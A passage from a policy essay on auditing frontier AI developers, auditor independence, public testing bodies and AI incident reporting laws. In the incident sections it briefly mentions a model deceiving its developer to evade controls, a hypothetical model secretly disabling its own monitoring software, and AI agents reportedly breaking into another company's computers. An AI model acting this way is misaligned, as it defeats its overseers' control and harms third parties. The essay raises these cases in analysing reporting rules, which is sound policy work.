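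At AAL-4, separate teams could inspect the training data themselves and compare it with records that the company can't secretly alter. Few law firms need that, and their money is probably better spent on an AAL-2 audit plus a contract that makes the company pay heavily if the promise is false.

The paper estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $5 million 20%. A law requiring AAL-2 audits of every AI company would therefore put some of them out of business.

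### The case for narrower access

Frontier developers tend to see outside assessors as helpers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes three functions for them. Assessors can confirm that a developer's tests work, test the developer's conclusions with a different method, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Developers may combine these functions, and the right mix depends partly on the model.

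Each person's access can then depend on their task. For example, a biologist hired by a company to write questions about dangerous viruses doesn't need to see its board minutes.

There are good reasons to limit auditors' access. Every additional person who can reach the model weights gives thieves another target. Privacy law may forbid a company from showing users' conversations to outsiders, and export controls may keep foreign auditors away from certain files. An auditor who works for three rivals may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Deep audits also take time from engineers who could be fixing the problems. Brundage and colleagues accept most of these concerns, so they tie access to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance.

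These reasons apply strongly to model weights, but much less to the records that show whether a company did what it promised. An auditor can read a release checklist in a locked room without learning how to build the model. If the developer chooses both the question and the documents, the auditor can only conclude that those documents are consistent with one another. The biologist's test may be excellent without showing whether anyone at the company read the results before the release.

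A law can therefore give auditors a right to everything relevant and let the company control how they see it. But those controls need limits, because an auditor who has to read 5,000 pages without taking notes can't write a report that anyone else could check.

### What the laws of 2026 require

The mandates differ most over whether anyone has to be audited at all.

| Mandate | Who must undergo an audit | Against what | With what access | What the public sees |
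|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, every year from 2028 | The law's safety duties, including the company's own safety framework | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | No standard for developers; criteria for auditors by 2028 | No right of access | The state's criteria for auditors |
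| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | None yet | None yet | Nothing about companies |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk | The risks that the code tells them to assess | Adequate access to the model | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risks |

Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to look beyond the models and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor's report must also describe serious departures from the rules, the auditor's methods and any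 conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The law has the same weakness as California's, because each company writes its own safety framework. Readers could at least use the published report to compare companies' plans.

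The access clause could support an AAL-1 audit or a deeper one, depending on who decides what is "reasonably necessary". The Act guarantees auditors the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under it. But it doesn't mention access to the models or interviews with staff, and it lets the company restrict note-taking and copying. A careful auditor will settle these points in the contract, before the company has bad news it might want to withhold.

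The company also redacts the report itself. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must usually describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive this redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report, the company may still redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. They should have given officials an explicit right to unredacted reports, because an official trying to establish a breach may otherwise know less than the company's board.

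An Illinois audit also does not lapse when the company changes its practices. If the auditor finishes in February 2028 and the company abandons a safeguard in March, the February report may remain the latest one for a year. The company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, but that disclosure would not reveal a failure to follow the framework.

A California law lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI as "independent verification organizations". A state agency must write the criteria for designating these auditors, and the procedures for suspending them, by 1 January 2028. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that no company has to hire one. Designated auditors must send the state an annual summary of their standards and methods.

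The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition isn't a neutral source, since it testified at hearings on the California bills. Still, setting up the register and standards before requiring audits makes sense, because a state without competent auditors will get bad audits.

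The legislature also removed a dangerous clause. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft, if someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims would have had to make that case without seeing most of the evidence behind the certificate. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case, so a careful company still gets some benefit from paying for one.

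Virginia has gone less far. HB 797 asks a legislative commission on technology to study how the state might license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

At the federal level, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives assessors no legal right to enter a company and the public no legal right to their findings. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. The question is still a good one, because a company that can pick any assessor may pick a lenient one. A voluntary scheme can start sooner than a law, and companies may let assessors see more when they don't fear a fine, but companies can leave at any time.

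The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate these models, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the company searched early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator.

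The second exception will matter most while evaluators are scarce. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support a market for evaluators with grants and competitions, which would also make the exception harder to use. Even without exceptions, the code's external evaluation would cover less than an Illinois audit, because the evaluators test a model but don't check whether the company's managers follow its safety rules. However, the AI Office receives the company's full safety report on each model, so European officials may still have more information than their counterparts in Illinois.

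### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than any of these governments. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

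The auditor mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, although the employer may then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

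The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool. Others may have concluded that they were exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer can decide for itself that its managers still make the real decision. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. This is the worst feature of the law's design, because even a diligent regulator wouldn't know which employers to investigate first.

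The regulator wasn't very diligent either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies. The staff also called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls never reached the agency.

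Illinois has avoided the first of these mistakes, because officials can check revenue and computing power without relying on a company's opinion of its own managers' judgement. A similar fix for hiring tools would require every large employer that uses one to file a short public statement, even if it considers itself exempt, so that failing to file would be a breach. The second mistake is easier to repeat. A handful of frontier developers are easier to watch than thousands of employers, but someone in the attorney general's office still has to read the reports and know when to doubt them.

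*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, also uses New York's law as a warning, arguing that it seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper adds that badly designed schemes can miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

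The first condition is that auditors examine whatever is most likely to cause serious harm, even if something else is easier to measure. New York's auditors calculate ratios from past decisions, which can't show whether a tool rejects people for a reason unrelated to the job. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that this condition is hard to meet, partly because assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system and to agree on which risks matter most.

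Protecting the public includes preventing companies from using a certificate as a shield. California's final text does this better than its early draft. Illinois does fairly well because companies must publish the audit report, which has to describe serious failures, but their control over redactions weakens this protection.

Illinois's rules are weakest on the harms that affect people most. Its safety frameworks cover only catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That excludes a chatbot that gives one patient at a time the wrong dose, a hiring tool that marks down carers, and a developer that trains on the confidential emails of its law-firm clients. Those firms will have to negotiate an audit before they sign the contract.

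## Keeping auditors and public testers independent

An auditor can earn more by being lenient when the client chooses and pays for the audit. Suppose a developer will renew an auditor's contract, worth $1 million in profit, only if this year's report is mild. The penalty for a dishonest report is $5 million, but the regulator catches only one in ten such reports. The expected penalty is $500,000, so leniency leaves the auditor $500,000 better off on average. This incentive can influence even an honest auditor, because someone who has to call a problem "serious" or "minor" can usually find a respectable reason to choose the word that keeps the client.

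An auditor stops profiting from leniency once the chance of detection rises above 20% or the penalty above $10 million. Legislators can easily raise the fine, but an audit firm with $2 million in assets can't pay more than that. Random assignment instead removes the gain from leniency, because an auditor can't win next year's contract with a mild report if a lottery decides who audits the developer.

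| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client decides on renewal, 10% detection | $1.0m | $0.5m | +$0.5m |
| Client decides on renewal, 30% detection | $1.0m | $1.5m | −$0.5m |
| Random assignment, 10% detection | $0 | $0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Random assignment, 10% detection, secret payment of $0.6m from the client | $0.6m | $0.5m | +$0.1m |
| Random assignment, no checks, auditor skips $0.3m of work | $0.3m | $0 | +$0.3m |

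Assignment therefore works only if somebody also checks the auditor's work. Otherwise, an auditor with nothing to gain from pleasing the client can still save money by doing very little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the water and air.

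The rules already looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

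The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
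- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. For fine particles in the air, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

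About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also inflate the 0.21 estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

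The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

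Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The bonus probably helped, since the readings auditors reported jumped when it began. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software runs the lottery, so officials can't choose the auditor either.

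### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest measure to carry over to AI. Suppose five developers each need a $1 million audit, and the regulator wants another $500,000 to repeat part of one audit. A levy of $1.1 million per developer would cover all of this, and no auditor would depend on a particular developer's goodwill. The fund has to pay enough for a thorough audit, since an underpaid auditor may skip some of the work.

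Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer and two of them have sold it advice, only one is left to choose. Having an official assign auditors would still stop them from winning renewal by pleasing the developer, though the official could use assignments as favours. An annual lottery would also waste the months that an auditor spends learning a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, and a non-renewable three-year term seems sensible for frontier AI.

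There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could repeat part of every audit, whereas no regulator can revisit every factory. If a repeat check catches a lenient audit half the time, checking 20% of audits gives the 10% detection rate in the example above. Checking all of them raises the detection rate to 50% and the expected penalty to $2.5 million.

That "half the time" is a guess, because many AI harms are harder to measure than smoke. A second team can trace the same 40 data sets or rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. But no instrument measures a company's safety culture, or the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and two honest auditors could disagree about both. In those cases, a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for guessing what the checker thinks.

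Planting known faults might work better. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. With the agreement of a developer's board, a regulator could plant a data set of invented client emails in the company's files and see whether the auditor finds it. This would show how carefully the auditor looks, but only for faults the regulator had thought of.

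### Financial auditors after Enron

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Clients still choose and pay their auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains despite public inspection. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

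Inspection seems to have improved at least some audits. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the procedures that companies use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors reported more faults in these audits, auditors gave more clients an adverse opinion, a formal finding that the client's controls have a serious weakness. These clients did have weak controls, so the auditors had not simply become more cautious. Audit fees also rose. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, but it agrees with the findings from Gujarat.

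The improvement doesn't appear to have come from clients leaving bad auditors. Lennox and another colleague, Jeffrey Pittman, examined 483 inspection reports from a two-year period and concluded, according to the magazine CFO, that negative reports did not reduce audit firms' market share. Clients either trusted their auditor to improve or learned little from the reports. Publishing grades for AI auditors will therefore probably do little unless a regulator can suspend the bad ones.

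Inspections also need to be unpredictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that audit teams could often predict which of their audits their own firm would inspect, and they put more effort into those. They kept working harder for that client after a bad rating, but returned to their old level of effort after a good one. An AI regulator should choose which audits to repeat by lottery, after the auditors have filed their reports.

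The PCAOB itself is changing. In June 2026 it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and its chairman outlined a new inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*) and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Investors can't tell from the results alone whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient.

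### Ways to pay and approve AI auditors

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central fund | Developers pay a levy, and the fund pays auditors | Whoever runs the fund gains power over auditors |
| Assignment | A lottery or an official picks the auditor | Few auditors are qualified and free of conflicts |
| Cooling-off period | Auditors can't move to a client, or from one, for a set time | It removes experts from a small pool |
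| Licensing or registration | Auditors need the state's permission, or must at least join a public list | Writing the criteria takes years |
| Professional certification | Individuals pass an exam and follow a code of conduct | It shows competence and leaves the payment unchanged |
| Competing private verifiers | The state licenses several firms and supervises them, and developers choose among them | Developers may choose the most lenient |

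Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on licences. Auditors held certificates that they could lose, and they could keep a client only for a limited time, but they still reported false passes on a large scale. Licensing is more useful when a regulator repeats some audits, because the regulator can then take away the licence of a firm too poor to pay a large fine.

Licensing or accreditation would also help buyers. In an interview for fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, chose accreditation as the first thing to build because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, was also interviewed and described helping clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Chowdhury attributes this to missing standards, but it also threatens independence,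 because a client that helps write the criteria can influence the result before the audit begins. Both interviewees sell this kind of work, so they would benefit from rules that make it more respectable.

Britain wants to build a trusted market of outside auditors, and certifying individuals would be one way to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted 524 companies working in AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of that market. A certificate could help a hospital choose among them, but a certified auditor who fears losing a client has the same reason to be lenient as an uncertified one. The roadmap is also a policy paper, so it doesn't bind the government that has since replaced the one that published it.

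Verifiers competing in a market could develop new methods faster than a government agency, and California's new scheme for designating auditors could become the basis for such a market. However, competition among auditors in Gujarat pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. A public supervisor would have to deter leniency, for example by giving two verifiers the same saved model and investigating when their findings differ widely.

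Someone other than the developer, such as an insurer or a large customer, could also pay for AI audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Insurers and customers would look hardest at risks to themselves, though, and an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has little reason to investigate the risk of a disaster that would cost society $1 billion.

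All of these schemes can suffer from capture, in which the industry gains control of its supervisor. Most people who know enough to write an exam for frontier auditors work for developers or sell services to them. A lottery run by software limits officials' discretion over each assignment, but somebody still decides who enters it. The supervisor should therefore publish its members' financial ties and the reasons for every rejected application.

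Strict independence rules also worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Suppose 60 people can lead an audit of a frontier developer, and 15 of them left such a company in the past two years. Barring people from all auditing for two years after they leave a developer would remove a quarter of the pool. If the ban covered only audits of their former employers, they could audit other companies, although some might still hope for a job at one of them. Barring auditors from joining a recent client would deal with that, but it would also make auditing a less attractive career.

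Licensing is slow as well. California has until 2028 to write its criteria, and several generations of models will appear before then. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites Steven Callander's economic argument that an industry gains political power while policymakers are still learning about it, so waiting makes effective rules harder to pass. The regulator could start with registration, listing any firm that discloses its clients, funding and methods. It could then begin repeating audits immediately and decide on licences once it knew what good audits look like.

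### CAISSI and the White House

A public testing body needs politicians to fund it, appoint its leaders and let it publish, though it doesn't need a client to renew its contract. The American testing centre, CAISI, has had trouble with all three. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

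In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned and that the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would be acting director. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors and asked why.

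In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The centre still published some work, including a joint assessment with Britain in July of Kimi K3's hacking ability. But Khanna objected that it had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study both and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

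The White House then became more directly involved with the centre's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to help manage the centre. In November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News quoted two anonymous former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally.

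Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. But a White House official had earlier told The Information that the reason for the change was poor coordination.

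Better coordination is a reasonable aim, since several agencies hold secret knowledge that testers need. The change also makes less legal difference than it might seem, because the president could already dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. The former officials described a new chain of command but gave no example of an altered finding. The pause in publication is a more concrete problem. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings with those of other testers, and would struggle to notice if somebody had changed one.

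The centre has support in both parties. In a June letter, the Republican senator Budd (2026) argued that more of its research would make American AI more competitive, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Congress might therefore be willing to protect it by law.

### Protecting money, leaders and publication

| What needs protection | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement | Remaining risk |
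|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | A yearly sum that politicians can easily cut | Funding for several years, or a levy on developers set by a formula | A later legislature can repeal it, and developers will lobby over the formula |
| Leadership | A director whom a minister can dismiss at will | A board with staggered fixed terms, and dismissal only for stated reasons | Courts may reject the protection, or parties may leave seats empty |
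| Publication | A minister approves each report | Automatic publication by a deadline, with written reasons for any delay | Officials may remove too much or press staff to soften drafts |

Protecting agency leaders from dismissal is legally difficult in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that prevented the president from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without cause. A similar rule for a single director of CAISSI would probably fail too.

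A right to publish looks more practical. For example, a statute could require the centre to publish each assessment within 60 days of finishing it. The White House could delay a report only with a signed order that gave Congress the reason and expired after 90 days. Officials could still keep the details of a weapon secret. The American car safety regulator is also part of the executive branch, and it routinely publishes its crash test results.

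Joint testing offers some protection for public testers' independence without a new law. Once British and American testers have both worked on an assessment, each government knows the other has the results, so neither can easily hide an unwelcome one. This protection lasts only while both governments want to keep testing together, and either could refuse to test a favoured company's model.

Wallsten, who heads the think tank Technology Policy Institute, proposes doing part of the work outside government, in a research institute with about 14 resident scholars, $12 million a year and an endowment that the donors could never take back. It would be far from any political capital, and the scholars would choose their own subjects. Wallsten designed it in response to earlier failures. The US government repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, Oxford University closed its Future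 of Humanity Institute in 2024, and industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards whatever the industry can agree on.

Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including the idea of a second-strike capability. But the US Air Force paid for much of RAND's early work, which makes it an awkward precedent for an endowment. This suggests that a patient government customer can also support original research, at least when it wants the answers.

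If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need a starting endowment of $300 million. Its annual budget would be larger than CAISSI's, and no politician could cut it. But the donors would choose the first trustees, and outsiders could not easily remove trustees who did a bad job. A legislature can at least replace the head of a failing agency or change its mandate.

The institute couldn't replace a public tester, because it wouldn't assess what particular models can do. For that reason, Wallsten thinks it wouldn't need access to companies' models or training data. It would study whether safety rules change companies' behaviour, how competition affects developers, and what happened in past incidents. Scholars could do much of this with public documents. Incidents would be the hardest to study, because the most important logs usually belong to the companies involved, and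 an endowment gives scholars no legal right to see them.

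## Reporting incidents and investigating them

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. Both can expose faults that no tester or auditor thought to look for, but only if someone notices the event, keeps the evidence and tells people who can act on it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, observed that most countries had no legal duty to report AI incidents and no standard procedure for handling them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, a California official concluded that the state's law didn't require a report.

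### From the first signal to a change in practice

Suppose the health chatbot tells a parent to give a small child an adult dose of a painkiller, and a pharmacist notices in time. Several people have to do their jobs before this near miss makes anyone safer.

1. Someone notices. The developer's monitoring software checks doses against adult limits, so the pharmacist's complaint is the only warning.
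2. Someone decides how serious it is. A support worker could file the complaint with 400 others about unhelpful answers, or send it to a doctor the same day.
3. The company preserves the evidence: the conversation, the model version, its hidden instructions and the names of the people who approved the latest changes.
4. The company reports the event to an authority, with whatever it knows so far.
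5. Investigators look for causes. They put 1,000 questions about children to the saved version and to the one before it, and find that an update in March shortened the answers by no longer asking the patient's age. They also find that the release test had no questions about children.
6. They publish the findings, without the family's details, so that other developers can check for the same fault.
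7. The developer restores the question about age and adds children to its release test. A few months later, someone checks that the wrong doses have stopped.

Developers need an easy way for outsiders to complain as well as good monitoring software, because software alone doesn't catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents were failures of running services, so the figure may not hold for injuries or discrimination. It also excludes incidents that nobody noticed, so monitors probably caught less than 61.7% of all incidents.

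More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms, and staff who spend all day dismissing false alarms will eventually dismiss a real incident. Different companies may also hold different parts of the evidence. The chatbot's developer might see a strange answer, the pharmacy app that uses the chatbot might see a complaint, and neither might realise that the two are related.

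Preserving evidence can conflict with fixing the problem. If a chatbot's instructions cause an incident, the developer should rewrite them quickly, but without a copy of the old ones nobody can reproduce the fault. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) lists incident response, retraining and data updates among the points at which things can go wrong. A sensible rule would require developers to save a copy before any repair, unless the delay would put someone in danger.

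### What companies must report, and by when

The laws differ most in what triggers a report.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same as California's |
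| Does it cover events without harm? | No | Only the deception | Only the deception |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Position in December 2026 | High-risk duties mostly postponed to December 2027 or later | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

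An AI tool that ranks emergency calls might mark a heart attack as a minor complaint, so that the ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The EU AI Act classes such tools as high-risk, so once its duties apply, the developer would have ten days to report the death. California and New York would not require a report, even if a frontier model powered the tool, because one death from a bad ranking fits none of their categories of reportable incidents.

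Conversely, if a frontier model secretly disables its monitoring software inside the developer's own offices and nobody is hurt, California may require a report while the European rule for high-risk systems does not.

Until December 2027, a company could argue that it has nothing to report under the European deadline because no system is legally high-risk yet. The public register has the same timing problem. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

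According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower reporting requirement spares companies paperwork, but the state will now learn of some dangers only after they have hurt someone, when the press may already have reported them.

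Reporting forms also differ in the information they require. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's draft template with proposals from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Commission asks which product failed, what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD asks for much more detail about how people were using the system, and whether misuse, human error or too much trust in the system played a part. CSET asks for technical documents, such as descriptions of the model and its data.

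Companies often don't know the cause of an incident on the second day, so a long first form gets poor answers. Even the dates can be unclear, because the Commission asks when an incident ended without saying whether it means the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The first form could ask only for the product, the version, the known harm and the relevant dates, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. A fuller report could follow a month later, and the authority should be able to demand the records it is based on.

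### Near misses and the burden of reporting them

If one wrong dose in 100 injures a child, an authority that hears only about injuries will learn of the problem after 100 wrong doses on average. With near-miss reports, it could learn after the first. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. CSET's researchers propose requiring companies to report every incident and near miss, however small.

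If each dangerous answer required its own report, a single health chatbot that gives 100 such answers a day would generate 36,500 reports a year. At 15 minutes per report, officials would need about 9,100 hours to read them, the work of five full-time people. They would mostly read about the same few faults and might miss a new one.

The solution is probably to count faults instead of events. The developer could file one report on wrong doses for children, with an estimate of how often they occur, and update it every three months. Serious harm and escapes from a developer's control would still need a report within days. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled when repeated failures count as one incident, so a company could put 40 different faults under one vague heading. The authority should be able to ask for a random sample of the underlying cases.

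Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also prefer periodic reports for most events. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer isn't worse off for looking hard for problems. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after it had dealt with the danger. In return, they want reporting to cover a wider range of events: those that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or reveal a security failure. An agency would adjust the list as it learned which reports were useful.

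California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The rule, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, sets a three-month schedule but lets the developer choose another reasonable one. The summaries are confidential, and because they cover risk assessments, they need not describe particular incidents.

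The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which preceded SB 53, proposed requiring developers to report some adverse events, its term for incidents, and letting users and other companies report voluntarily. It advised starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience. SB 53 starts with a narrow list and also lets members of the public submit reports. The risk is that a narrow list produces almost no reports, which would leave legislators without evidence of which harms to add.

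Voluntary reporting could cover some of the rest. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub, probably at NIST, where developers and whistleblowers could tell the government about failures and dangerous abilities. Aviation has a successful model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots have a strong reason to report, because they may otherwise have their licences suspended. An AI company that expects no penalty for staying silent has much less to gain from a waiver, so voluntary reporting will work best alongside an enforced duty to report.

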